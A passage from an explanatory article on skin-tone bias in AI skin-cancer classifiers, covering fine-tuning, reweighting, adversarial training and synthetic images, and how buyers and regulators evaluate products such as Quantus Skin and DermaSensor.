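5. Measure what else each edit changes, and have dermatologists look at a sample of the images.
6. Repeat the audit on retrained classifiers and on some trained with different data.
7. If the audit uses concept activation vectors, first check that they separate images with the feature from images without it. Then use several layers and many runs.

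None of the study's seven knobs controlled skin tone, but the melanoma logit rose by 0.23 to 0.60 for each 10-point fall in image lightness, on a scale of 0 to 100. The earlier edits of background skin suggested an effect in the same direction, but here the whole image got darker, so the cause could be the lesion, the skin or the lighting.

An auditor could use two networks as positive controls to test whether a method can distinguish a response to skin tone from a response to poor lighting. The auditor would train the first to separate dark from light background skin in well-lit images of similar lesions. The second would learn to separate the same photographs at normal and reduced exposure, using darkened copies that software can produce from any collection. If the audit gave the same answer for both networks, it could not distinguish the two responses. The first network would be much harder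 to build because it needs many images of dark skin with reliable skin tone labels.

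## Reducing the gap between skin tones

When an audit shows that a classifier misses more cancers on dark skin, its developers can train it on more images of dark skin, change how much each existing image counts in training, remove information about skin tone from the network's internal values, or generate artificial images. The gap also narrows if accuracy falls on light skin and stays the same on dark skin, so the results for each group matter more than the difference between them.

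### Adding images of dark skin

Daneshjou and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, fine-tuning, on DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model, two of the classifiers that had done worse on dark skin in DDI. They continued training the finished networks on 60% of DDI, used 20% to choose the best version of each network and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with 20 random splits and averaged the AUCs.

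| Classifier | Types I–II, before | Types I–II, after | Types V–VI, before | Types V–VI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Both classifiers ended up slightly better on dark skin than on light, and neither got worse on light skin. This took surprisingly few images, since each split's training set contained only about 29 cancers on dark skin.

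The result may not hold elsewhere, because the training and test images all came from Stanford clinics, where staff usually photograph lesions with a clinic phone from about six inches away. The networks may partly have learned to handle Stanford's photographs or to recognise the uncommon cancers in DDI. Each test set had only about ten cancers per skin tone group. The 95% interval for DeepDerm on dark skin, 0.69 to 0.80, looks narrow because it describes how much the average varied between random splits of the same photographs, not what to expect with new patients. The study doesn't report sensitivities for the fine-tuned networks, so it is unclear how many cancers they would miss at a fixed threshold.

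The researchers also retrained DeepDerm on its original data with three methods designed to make networks more robust. GroupDRO concentrates on the group of training images with the highest error, while CORAL and CDANN push the network to represent different groups in similar ways. The gap remained, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.63 on light skin and 0.45 to 0.50 on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues take this as further evidence that the problem was a lack of diverse training data. But they defined the groups by data source and diagnosis, not by skin tone, so the experiment doesn't show how well these methods would work if they targeted errors on dark skin.

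Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, concludes that dark skin might need more training images than light skin for the same accuracy, but the test was too small to support or refute this. Two networks learned to tell melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, one from 150 images of skin types I–III and the other from 150 images of types IV–V. Each network had only 30 test images, and the published percentages correspond to 17 correct answers for the first network and 15 for the second.

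### Balancing the training data

Pope and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because training sets contain few images of dark skin. Five-sixths of their 3,623 ISIC images showed light skin. They discarded benign images until benign and malignant ones were equally common, then discarded light images until light and dark ones were too, which left about 500 images. A network trained on two-thirds of these still flagged a smaller share of dark images (34.2%) than light ones (50.0%), and the researchers concluded that imbalance had not caused the bias.

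The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Equalising skin tone as the last step had unbalanced the diagnoses, so 44 of the 76 light validation images showed cancer, compared with 24 of the 79 dark ones. A perfect classifier would have flagged 57.9% of the light images and 30.4% of the dark ones, a wider gap than the one observed. The study's tables also allow a comparison of sensitivity.

| Training data | Cancers found, types I–II | Cancers found, types III–IV | Gap |
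|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 157 of 240 (65%) | 15 of 27 (56%) | 10 points |
| Balanced images | 32 of 44 (73%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 14 points |

The gap did not shrink, but the margins of error are about 20 points for the first row and 24 for the second, so either row is compatible with no gap or with a gap of 30 points. Balancing also lowered specificity from 86% to 69% on light skin and from 91% to 76% on dark skin, probably because the second network was trained on far fewer images, a higher share of which showed cancer.

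A better-designed experiment examined sex and age instead of skin tone. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built training sets from ISIC images with exact proportions of men and women, or of different age groups, and tested the resulting networks on balanced images. Differences in performance between the sexes came mainly from imbalance in the training data, but the networks did best on younger patients whatever the proportions. Skin tone could follow either pattern. If low contrast makes lesions on dark skin harder to classify, balancing the training data would narrow the gap but not close it.

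### Giving rare skin tones more weight

Developers don't have to discard light images to reduce their influence. During training, each image contributes an error, called its loss, and reweighting multiplies the loss by a larger number for rarer kinds of image. The usual version assigns one weight to each combination of skin type and diagnosis. Paxton and colleagues instead based the weights on their continuous measure, the distance, *d*, between an image's ITA values and those of the typical training image. They drew a smoothed histogram of the distances, whose height, *f*(*d*), shows how common images at that distance are. They then multiplied each image's loss by

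*w*(*d*) = 1 − (*f*(*d*) − *f*min) / (*f*max − *f*min)

Suppose the histogram's height ranges from 0.1 to 2.1. An image with a common skin tone, where the height is 1.9, gets a weight of 0.1. An image with a rare tone, where the height is 0.3, gets a weight of 0.9, so it counts nine times as much. An image at the peak gets a weight of zero and has no effect on training.

On HAM10000, the method often weakened the link between how common a skin tone was in the training data and how accurate the network was for it. It did so for 7 of the 11 distance measures with ResNet50 and for about half of them with a vision transformer.

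These results provide almost no evidence about dark skin, because only 12 of the 1,980 test images were classed as type V and 4 as type VI. The ordinary method with categories raised ResNet50's accuracy on type VI from 25% to 75%, a difference of two images, and lowered another network's from 50% to 25%, a difference of one image. The skin types also came from ITA, and Kalb and colleagues' check of the same collection suggests that the darkest images are probably dim photographs of lighter skin. If so, reweighting them would teach the network more about poor lighting than about dark skin. Even with correct labels, a network can memorise a handful of heavily weighted images without learning anything that applies to other patients.

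### Removing skin tone from the network's features

Another approach tries to stop the network from using skin tone at all. In adversarial training, two parts of a network work against each other. The method called Turning a Blind Eye (TABE) works roughly as follows:

1. The main part of the network converts an image into a list of numbers, its features.
2. One small network predicts the diagnosis from the features, and another predicts the skin type from the same features.
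3. Training adjusts the skin type predictor to be as accurate as possible.
4. Training then adjusts the main part to make the diagnosis more accurate and the skin type predictions less informative.
5. The last two steps repeat until the skin type predictor does little better than guessing.

The fourth step needs a penalty that is lowest when the skin type predictor is completely unsure. With two skin tone groups, and a predicted probability *p* that the skin is dark, a suitable one is

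penalty = −½ × (ln *p* + ln(1 − *p*))

If the predictor is 90% sure that the skin is dark, the penalty is 1.20. At 50%, the penalty is 0.69, its lowest value. A confident prediction gets the same penalty whether it is right or wrong, so the main part of the network cannot lower the penalty by making dark skin look light.

In *LesionTABE*, Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu (2026) combined this method with features from LesionCLIP, a model pretrained on 438,000 pairs of skin images and text. They trained on Fitzpatrick17k and tested on PAD-UFES-20. Their fairness measure divides the classifier's lowest accuracy in any skin tone group by its highest, separately for malignant and benign lesions, and averages the two ratios. A score of 1 means that the classifier is equally accurate for every group on each type of lesion.

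| Source of features | Fairness without TABE | Fairness with TABE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, an ordinary network | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| LesionCLIP | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The full system also had the best balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 71.8%, a relative improvement of about 5% over the ordinary network. LesionCLIP alone accounted for about a third of the fairness gain, although it was trained mostly on images of light skin. Better features may therefore improve fairness even without new images of dark skin.

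The gain is uncertain, however, because PAD-UFES-20 has only five cancers on type V skin and one on type VI. If type VI counts as a separate group, its sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%, depending on whether the classifier detects that one cancer. Results from a single dataset can also be unreliable. With the ordinary network's features, FairDisCo, a rival adversarial method, had the best fairness score on held-out Fitzpatrick17k images (0.81) but the worst on PAD-UFES-20 (0.39).

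The main objection to removing skin tone is that the classifier may need it to interpret a lesion. Judging white under the ABCD rule requires comparing it with the surrounding skin, and Pham and colleagues note that background pigment can affect how clinicians read dermoscopic features. A dermatologist who could not tell how dark a patient's skin was would find it harder to judge whether a brown edge was faint or a grey area unusual. A network without that information could have the same difficulty and might perform worse on every skin tone.

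Removing information about skin tone can also remove information about the diagnosis. In Pope and colleagues' validation set, cancer was nearly twice as common in images of light skin as in images of dark skin. A feature that identified cancer perfectly would therefore also weakly predict skin tone, and adversarial training would penalise it. Developers can avoid this by comparing skin tones only among images with the same diagnosis, so that training penalises a feature only if it predicts skin tone among cancers or among benign lesions.

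*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that, for retinal scans, methods for removing demographic shortcuts could make networks fairer on data like their training data, with little loss of AUC. Its analysis of ISIC images covered only sex and age, for which the gaps were already below two percentage points. It therefore does not show whether a classifier can work well without information about skin tone, which changes how the lesion itself looks.

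### Generating images of dark skin

Image generators can produce thousands of pictures of cancer on dark skin. In *DermDiff*, Munia and Imran (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, on the images of benign and malignant growths in Fitzpatrick17k. Each training image came with a short text giving its skin tone and diagnosis. They then generated 60,000 images, 10,000 for each combination of three skin tones and two diagnoses.

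On DDI, a classifier trained on real and generated images had an AUC of 0.72 on light skin and 0.58 on dark skin, compared with 0.70 and 0.51 for one trained only on Fitzpatrick17k. Both groups benefited, but 0.58 is still poor. Accuracy would have been misleading because a third classifier, trained on ISIC, was right for 76% of the images of dark skin with an AUC of only 0.52. Calling every lesion in those images benign would have been right for 77%.

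*Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (Carrión and Norouzi, 2026) describes a later system that relies less on generated content. Carrión and Norouzi removed the lesions from DDI photographs to create 309 images of healthy skin, then pasted real lesions onto them. This produced 80,427 images and worked even for diseases with a single example. For more common diseases, they also trained generators that produced another 185,400 images.

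A classifier trained on these images and then fine-tuned on real ones was right for 90.9% of held-out DDI images, compared with 82.4% for one trained only on real images. But the gains from artificial images alone were uneven:

| Training images | Accuracy, types I–II | Accuracy, types III–IV | Accuracy, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 83.3% | 74.6% | 89.7% |
| Healthy skin and pasted lesions | 82.1% | 78.4% | 82.9% |
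| Generated lesions | 86.3% | 82.5% | 85.2% |
| All the artificial images | 88.9% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Artificial images could more than replace real ones for light and medium skin, but not for dark skin. The researchers left out artificial images based on test photographs, but they don't describe retraining the image generators without those photographs. Some information about the test photographs may therefore still have reached the classifier.

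### The circularity objection

A generator trained on few images of cancer on dark skin may depict it inaccurately. Fitzpatrick17k has about 206 images of cancer on types V and VI, according to *LesionTABE*, and *DermDiff* generated 10,000 malignant images on dark skin. The extra images can vary the angle, background and position of the lesion, but the appearance of the cancer has to be based on those 206 images or on assumptions from lighter skin. Such assumptions can be wrong for skin disease. Psoriasis, for example, is often salmon pink on light skin but greyish or violet on dark skin. A generator could produce convincing images of pink patches on brown skin, and a classifier trained on them would learn the wrong colour.

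Measurements of image quality support this concern. In *FairSkin*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a generator on Fitzpatrick17k images of five diseases, divided into three groups that they labelled by race. Each combination of disease and group had between 12 and 412 images. Generated images for the group they call African were less like the real ones, judged by a standard score that compares image statistics. That score tends to be worse when there are few real images to compare with, so it may exaggerate the difference.

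One reply is that a generator can combine the structure of a melanoma learned from light skin with a background learned from images of benign growths on dark skin. This is plausible for features that look similar on all skin tones, but it would not work for a disease that looks different on dark skin. Pasting real lesions from light skin onto dark skin avoids inventing the disease's appearance, but the lesions keep the colours they had on light skin. The images with repainted backgrounds used to retrain networks in *CAMEO* had the same problem, and the networks barely improved on real images of dark skin.

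Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairGen*, added knowledge from outside the dataset by asking physicians to choose which of two generated images better matched a description. They then trained the generator further to favour the features the physicians preferred. In a blinded comparison, experts judged that the generated skin image showed the disease better than a real one 85% of the time. But real disease often looks atypical, and a generator that produces only textbook cases could leave a classifier unprepared for the others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that plausible images can still contain false signs of disease.

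The best way to answer doubts about generated images is to test the classifier on real patients. If adding the images helps it find more real cancers on dark skin, they are useful even if they are partly wrong. *DermDiff* offers modest evidence of this kind. The ISIC pipeline by Shabu and colleagues doesn't, because they tested their classifier on a mixture of real and generated images. They report 92.1% accuracy at separating lesions of pigment cells from all others. That task puts melanomas and harmless moles in the same class, so the accuracy doesn't measure how well the classifier detects cancer.

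### Closing the gap by making one group worse

Developers could close any gap in sensitivity without improving the classifier. If it finds 90 of 100 cancers on light skin and 60 of 100 on dark skin, they could raise the threshold for light skin until it finds only 60 there too. The classifier would then miss 30 more cancers. Retraining can accidentally have a similar effect, narrowing the gap by lowering sensitivity on light skin.

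The first two results columns in the table show figures before and after each change for the group that initially did better.

| Change | Better group | Worse group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning DeepDerm on DDI (AUC) | Light: 0.61 to 0.72 | Dark: 0.50 to 0.74 | 0.11 to 0.02, reversed |
| *DermDiff*, tested on DDI (AUC) | Light: 0.70 to 0.72 | Dark: 0.51 to 0.58 | 0.19 to 0.14 |
| *DermDiff*, tested on dermoscopic images (AUC) | Light: 0.77 to 0.69 | Dark: 0.63 to 0.68 | 0.14 to 0.01 |
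| Carrión and Norouzi, trained on Fitzpatrick17k and tested on DDI (accuracy) | Dark: 87.5% to 77.5% | Light: 64.3% to 64.3% | 23 to 13 points |

*DermDiff* left a much smaller gap between skin tones on dermoscopic images than on DDI. However, results improved for both groups on DDI, whereas most of the narrowing on dermoscopic images came from a fall in AUC on light skin. The dermoscopic comparison is also between a classifier trained on ISIC and one trained on a different mix of images. A model estimated the skin tones, and its versions trained with real images recognised dark skin in only 40–50% of the DDI images that showed it.

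The last row is the clearest example. All three fairness scores that Carrión and Norouzi report for this experiment improved after they added generated images, but accuracy stayed at 64.3% on light skin and fell from 82.2% to 80.0% on medium skin and from 87.5% to 77.5% on dark skin. The percentages fit test groups of 28, 45 and 40 images, so the classifier got five fewer images right, four of them showing dark skin. Such a small drop could be due to chance, but the fairness scores don't reflect it. One score, the lowest group accuracy divided by the highest, rose from 0.73 (64.3/87.5) to 0.80 (64.3/80.0) only because the highest accuracy fell.

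To see how a change reduced the gap between skin tones, an auditor needs the sensitivity and specificity for each skin tone before and after the change, on the same test images and at the thresholds the developers plan to use. Counts are best because they show how many cancers the new version finds that the old one missed, and how many it misses that the old one found, which a difference, ratio or average cannot show. Specificity shows whether a smaller gap came with more unnecessary biopsies.

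A fall in sensitivity on light skin does not necessarily mean that patients are worse off, because the new version may only have stopped using a shortcut, such as rulers in the images. Developers can check by running both versions on images from a clinic that doesn't use rulers. If the new version's sensitivity on light skin is lower there too, it is missing cancers that the old one would have found.

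## Judging a product that is already on sale

Hospitals, regulators and doctors evaluating a skin lesion classifier usually can't see the network's weights or its training images. They can only give it images of lesions and look at the outputs. This allows the most important test, which is comparing the outputs with biopsy results for lesions on light and dark skin. Most methods for finding the features behind a score need more access, so outsiders may find that a product fails without learning why.

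### Which tests still work

| Test | What the tester needs | Possible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity by skin tone | New images with biopsy results and recorded skin tone | Yes |
| The same lesion with and without ink, a ruler or dim light | Willing patients | Yes |
| Two photographs or scans of the same lesion | Willing patients | Yes |
| AUC, or whether the score depends on asymmetry or colour | A numerical score for every lesion | Only if the product displays one |
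| Added tints and repainted backgrounds | A way to upload edited images | Sometimes |
| Counts of dark skin in the training data | The vendor's records | Only if the vendor shares them |
| Grad-CAM, concept activation vectors, generators trained against the classifier | The network's weights | No |
| Null classifiers of the same design | The network's design and training data | No |

DeGrave and colleagues got around the lack of access by rebuilding two phone apps from their installation files, but few buyers could do this.

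Many products show only a verdict, which hides changes in the score that are too small to alter it. Suppose dim light lowers a melanoma's score from 0.70 to 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5, the product still labels the lesion suspicious and the tester sees no change, although slightly dimmer light would make the product miss the cancer. The tester should therefore photograph each lesion at several light levels and note where the verdict changes.

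The images also have to be new, because a vendor may have trained on ISIC or Fitzpatrick17k and an outsider can't check for overlap. A single clinic will rarely see enough cancers on dark skin to measure sensitivity, but within a few months it can measure false alarms and how much repeat photographs change the result.

### Ten phone apps

Researchers at Northwestern Medicine tested ten skin cancer apps on photographs of lesions from nearly 200 patients and compared the results with doctors' assessments. They published the study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026. According to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026), no app met the accuracy benchmarks for both detecting worrying lesions and clearing benign ones. One app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas.

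An app should have to meet both benchmarks, because it could meet one of them by giving every lesion the same verdict. Twenty melanomas were enough to show that the app that missed them all has low sensitivity, since the upper end of the 95% interval is only about 16%.

ABC News gives no results by skin tone, and 20 melanomas are too few for a useful comparison. The study is good evidence against relying on these apps, but it can't show whether they are worse for people with dark skin.

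### Quantus Skin in the Basque Country

Quantus Skin is meant to help general practitioners in the Basque Country refer patients with suspicious lesions to dermatologists in order of urgency. *Mole or cancer?* (2025), by the Spanish investigative newsroom Civio, describes how the Basque health service, Osakidetza, came to test it. In 2022, Osakidetza awarded a €1.6 million contract for medical imaging software to Transmural Biotech, which belongs to the insurer Asisa. The contract required a sensitivity and specificity of at least 85%.

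In a clinical study by dermatologists at Ramón y Cajal Hospital and researchers at Complutense University, both in Madrid, Quantus Skin had a sensitivity of 69.1% and a specificity of 80.2% for melanoma. It missed 31% of the melanomas, even though its maker helped fund the study and gave technical assistance. The study team argues that a tool for sorting referrals can give up some sensitivity to avoid overloading specialists. Dermatologists who spoke to Civio disagreed, and one wanted a sensitivity of at least 92%.

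The company's chief executive, David Fernández Rodríguez, blamed photographs that did not follow the instructions. But the dermatologists in the Madrid study specialise in photographing lesions, so general practitioners would probably do no better. Fernández Rodríguez also pointed to the product's negative predictive value, the share of lesions it calls harmless that are harmless. This can look excellent when cancer is uncommon. Among 1,000 lesions that include 50 melanomas, a product with Quantus Skin's accuracy would call about 762 benign lesions and 15 melanomas harmless. Its negative predictive value would be 98%, compared with 95% for a product that called every lesion harmless.

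The developers trained Quantus Skin on just over 56,000 ISIC images and then on images of 513 patients from Ramón y Cajal, all white. The Madrid study did not test whether skin colour affected its accuracy, and lists this as a main limitation. There is therefore no evidence that Quantus Skin works on dark skin, and nobody has shown that it does worse there.

When Civio asked about this, Fernández Rodríguez replied, "What I am making available is a tool, with its limitations," and said that the Basque Country was the customer. But more than 60,000 people there come from North or sub-Saharan Africa and nearly 164,000 from Latin America. The Basque government's entry for the product lists no need for measures against discrimination. In February 2025, Osakidetza said that Quantus Skin had passed validation and was being integrated into its systems. By July, it was telling Civio that it was still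 testing the product and would decide based on the results.

### DermaSensor and darker skin

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, publishes much more about the products it authorises. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over with a lesion they already find suspicious. The device shines white light into the lesion through a fibre-optic tip and measures the light that scatters back, rather than taking a photograph. Software analyses the brightness at 47 wavelengths and displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further".

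The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc.* (2024), shows that the training data included few people known to have dark skin. Of the 700 with a recorded Fitzpatrick type, eight had type V and three had type VI.

The main trial included 1,005 people with 1,579 lesions, all of which doctors biopsied. DermaSensor flagged 95.5% of the cancers and severely atypical moles, compared with 83.0% for the doctors in the trial. But its specificity was only 20.7%, compared with their 54.2%. It flagged 24 of the 29 melanomas (83%), a rate not much higher than its 79% for benign lesions.

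The table gives the results by skin type. Its last column covers the 913 benign lesions in the FDA's melanoma analysis.

| Fitzpatrick type | People in the trial | Melanomas and severely atypical moles flagged | Benign lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 99 | 10 of 10 | 16 of 83 (19%) |
| II | 278 | 11 of 12 | 50 of 205 (24%) |
| III | 352 | 11 of 14 | 65 of 304 (21%) |
| IV | 148 | 4 of 5 | 43 of 164 (26%) |
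| V | 110 | 5 of 6 | 37 of 142 (26%) |
| VI | 18 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 15 (33%) |

On skin types IV to VI, the device flagged 10 of 12 lesions and the doctors 8 of 12. The FDA considers this "suggestive of a margin of safety", but the margin is two lesions, and the 95% interval for the device's sensitivity runs from about 55% to 95%.

Even these 12 lesions may provide little evidence about dark brown skin. The trial recorded skin type by how easily people burn and tan, and 128 participants were classed as type V or VI. Only 29 of the 1,005 participants described themselves as anything other than white, so at least 99 of those 128 described themselves as white. Some of them may have been Hispanic people with brown skin, since 79 participants were Hispanic or Latino, but only seven participants were Black. The trial also excluded palms, soles and the skin under nails, which account for a larger share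 of melanomas in Black patients.

There is even less evidence on how doctors use the device. In one study, 77 primary care doctors judged images of lesions before and after seeing DermaSensor's result. Their average sensitivity for melanoma rose from 68.8% to 75.4%. On type IV skin, sensitivity fell from 72.7% to 57.8%, but those figures are based on only two lesions. There were three lesions on type V skin and none on type VI.

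The FDA summary also includes a test that a buyer could repeat, in which doctors scanned the same lesions several times. Overall, repeat scans gave the same result 84.2% of the time. For "Monitor" results, agreement was only 46.0%, so a single "Monitor" result is weak grounds for sending a patient home.

Under the device's listed limitations, which include the lack of melanoma data for skin types IV to VI, doctors should base referral of suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients mainly on clinical concern. To address the shortage of evidence, the FDA also ordered further testing after launch in people representative of the US population, including groups with few melanomas in the trials, according to The Hospitalist and Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*. Anyone considering the device should ask the company for those results.

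### What regulators now require

Tests on darker skin that are left until after launch may never be done. In July 2022, a panel of FDA advisers unanimously supported including all skin types in studies of skin lesion devices, but was willing to let a study proceed without them. The minutes record a concern that companies might then lose the motivation to collect data from people with darker skin (FDA, 2022).

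In March 2026, the FDA set new rules for devices that help dermatologists assess suspicious lesions (*General and Plastic Surgery Devices*, 2026). Makers no longer need the FDA's strictest form of approval, though most of the advisers it consulted had wanted more evidence first. In exchange, makers must test their devices across skin types and analyse the results for each relevant group. The label must describe the people in the training data and name any groups for whom the device may not work as expected. DermaSensor falls under a separate rule because its users are not dermatologists.

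The new rules require a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions that are likely to spread, unless the maker can justify a lower figure. They set no minimum number of cancers for any skin type, and the 90% applies to all patients together. A device that found 175 of 190 melanomas on light skin and 6 of 10 on dark skin would meet the requirement, with 181 of 200 overall (90.5%). A buyer would have to read the results by group to notice the four missed melanomas on dark skin.

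The FDA can also require studies after launch, and generally expects each study to finish enrolling patients within three years of the agency approving its plan. Until then, doctors may be using a device with little evidence of how well it works on some of their patients. As of March 2026, the FDA had not authorised any consumer phone app for assessing skin lesions.

Nevisense, one of the devices covered by the new rules, comes from SciBase, according to the FDA documents on Innolitics. It measures how a lesion responds to a weak electric current. Dermatology Times' *AI enabled devices equip PCPs to provide specialty care* gives its sensitivity for melanoma as 96% and its specificity as 34%, but a buyer can't judge from these overall figures how it performs on dark skin.

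The exploratory NHS comparison of the British classifier DERM found similar sensitivity across Fitzpatrick types when clinicians checked its decisions. According to Górecki and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act classes medical AI as high-risk. A buyer there still needs the results by skin type, because the legal category doesn't show how many cancers a product misses.

### A foundation model against 652 physicians

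A buyer may also hear that newer models match dermatologists. The July 2026 study in *JAMA Dermatology* is one of the better tests of this claim because its 1,117 cases were chosen to include rare and difficult lesions and photographs of uneven quality. The models and 652 physicians, from beginners in dermoscopy to dermatologists with more than ten years' experience, had to choose among nine diagnostic categories.

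The ASCO Post reports that physicians were right 65.9% of the time on average, and the most experienced group 74.2%. The foundation model PanDerm reached 72.2% from dermoscopic images alone. A version that also received clinical photographs and patient information reached only 66.3%, and an older convolutional network reached 56.7%. Evidence for one version of a product therefore doesn't reliably show how another will perform, even when the newer one uses more information.

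PanDerm looked stronger at separating benign from malignant lesions, with a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy of 0.82. If both figures come from the same threshold, they imply a sensitivity of only about 70%, close to the figure dermatologists criticised in Quantus Skin. A lower threshold would raise sensitivity, so a buyer needs to know which threshold the vendor chose.

The ASCO Post describes the physicians' experience in detail but doesn't give the patients' skin types, so a hospital can't assume that the results apply to its own patients with dark skin.

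### Questions for a vendor

Missed cancers are the natural place to start. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a UK study of more than 2,300 GPs, patients and members of the public, in which every group cared most about avoiding missed cancers. Participants also strongly supported testing on a wide range of skin tones.

The answers below are for an invented phone-based classifier for general practitioners.

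| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| How many cancers did it find in each skin tone group, at the threshold you sell? | Monk shades 1–3: 276 of 300 (92%). Shades 4–6: 182 of 200 (91%). Shades 7–10: 108 of 120 (90%). |
| How many benign lesions did it clear? | Shades 1–3: 420 of 700 (60%). Shades 4–6: 354 of 600 (59%). Shades 7–10: 290 of 500 (58%). |
| How did you record skin tone? | Two people rated each patient's inner upper arm in the clinic. |
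| Who ran the test, and on whom? | A university hospital, on patients from four clinics that supplied no training images. Every patient had a biopsy or a year of follow-up. |
| Whose images did you train it on? | 21,000 patients, of whom 2,900 had shades 7–10. Of those, 310 had a cancer confirmed by biopsy. |
| Does it help the doctors who use it? | On shades 7–10, GPs referred 90 of the 120 cancers without it and 105 with it. |
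| Do repeat photographs agree? | We photographed 400 lesions twice, with different phones. It cleared 220 the first time and flagged 12 of those the second time. |
| Where should we not use it? | On palms, soles and nails. Our test included only 14 acral melanomas. |
| What has changed since the test? | Nothing. We will repeat the test if we retrain the classifier or move the threshold. |

The counts let the buyer check the vendor's claims. Sensitivity is 2 percentage points lower on the darkest skin than on the lightest, with a 95% interval from about 4 points higher to 8 points lower. If the buyer had set 10 points as the largest acceptable gap, this product would pass. "Tested on all skin types" would be a poor answer to the first question, because DermaSensor's trial included all six types but only one melanoma or severely atypical mole on type VI skin.

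A vendor who admits a product's limits is more useful than one who claims it works for everyone. Dermatologists at Virgen del Rocío hospital in Seville, who developed their own classifier for research, told Civio that only two or three of the roughly 150 melanomas they see each year are acral. They left acral melanomas out of the training data and say nobody should use the classifier on acral lesions.

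The buyer can write the agreed figures for each skin tone into the contract, along with the right to withdraw if the product falls short of them on local patients. A required minimum is of little use if nothing happens when the product misses it. Osakidetza's contract required a sensitivity of 85%, but three years later Osakidetza was still testing a product with a published sensitivity of 69%.
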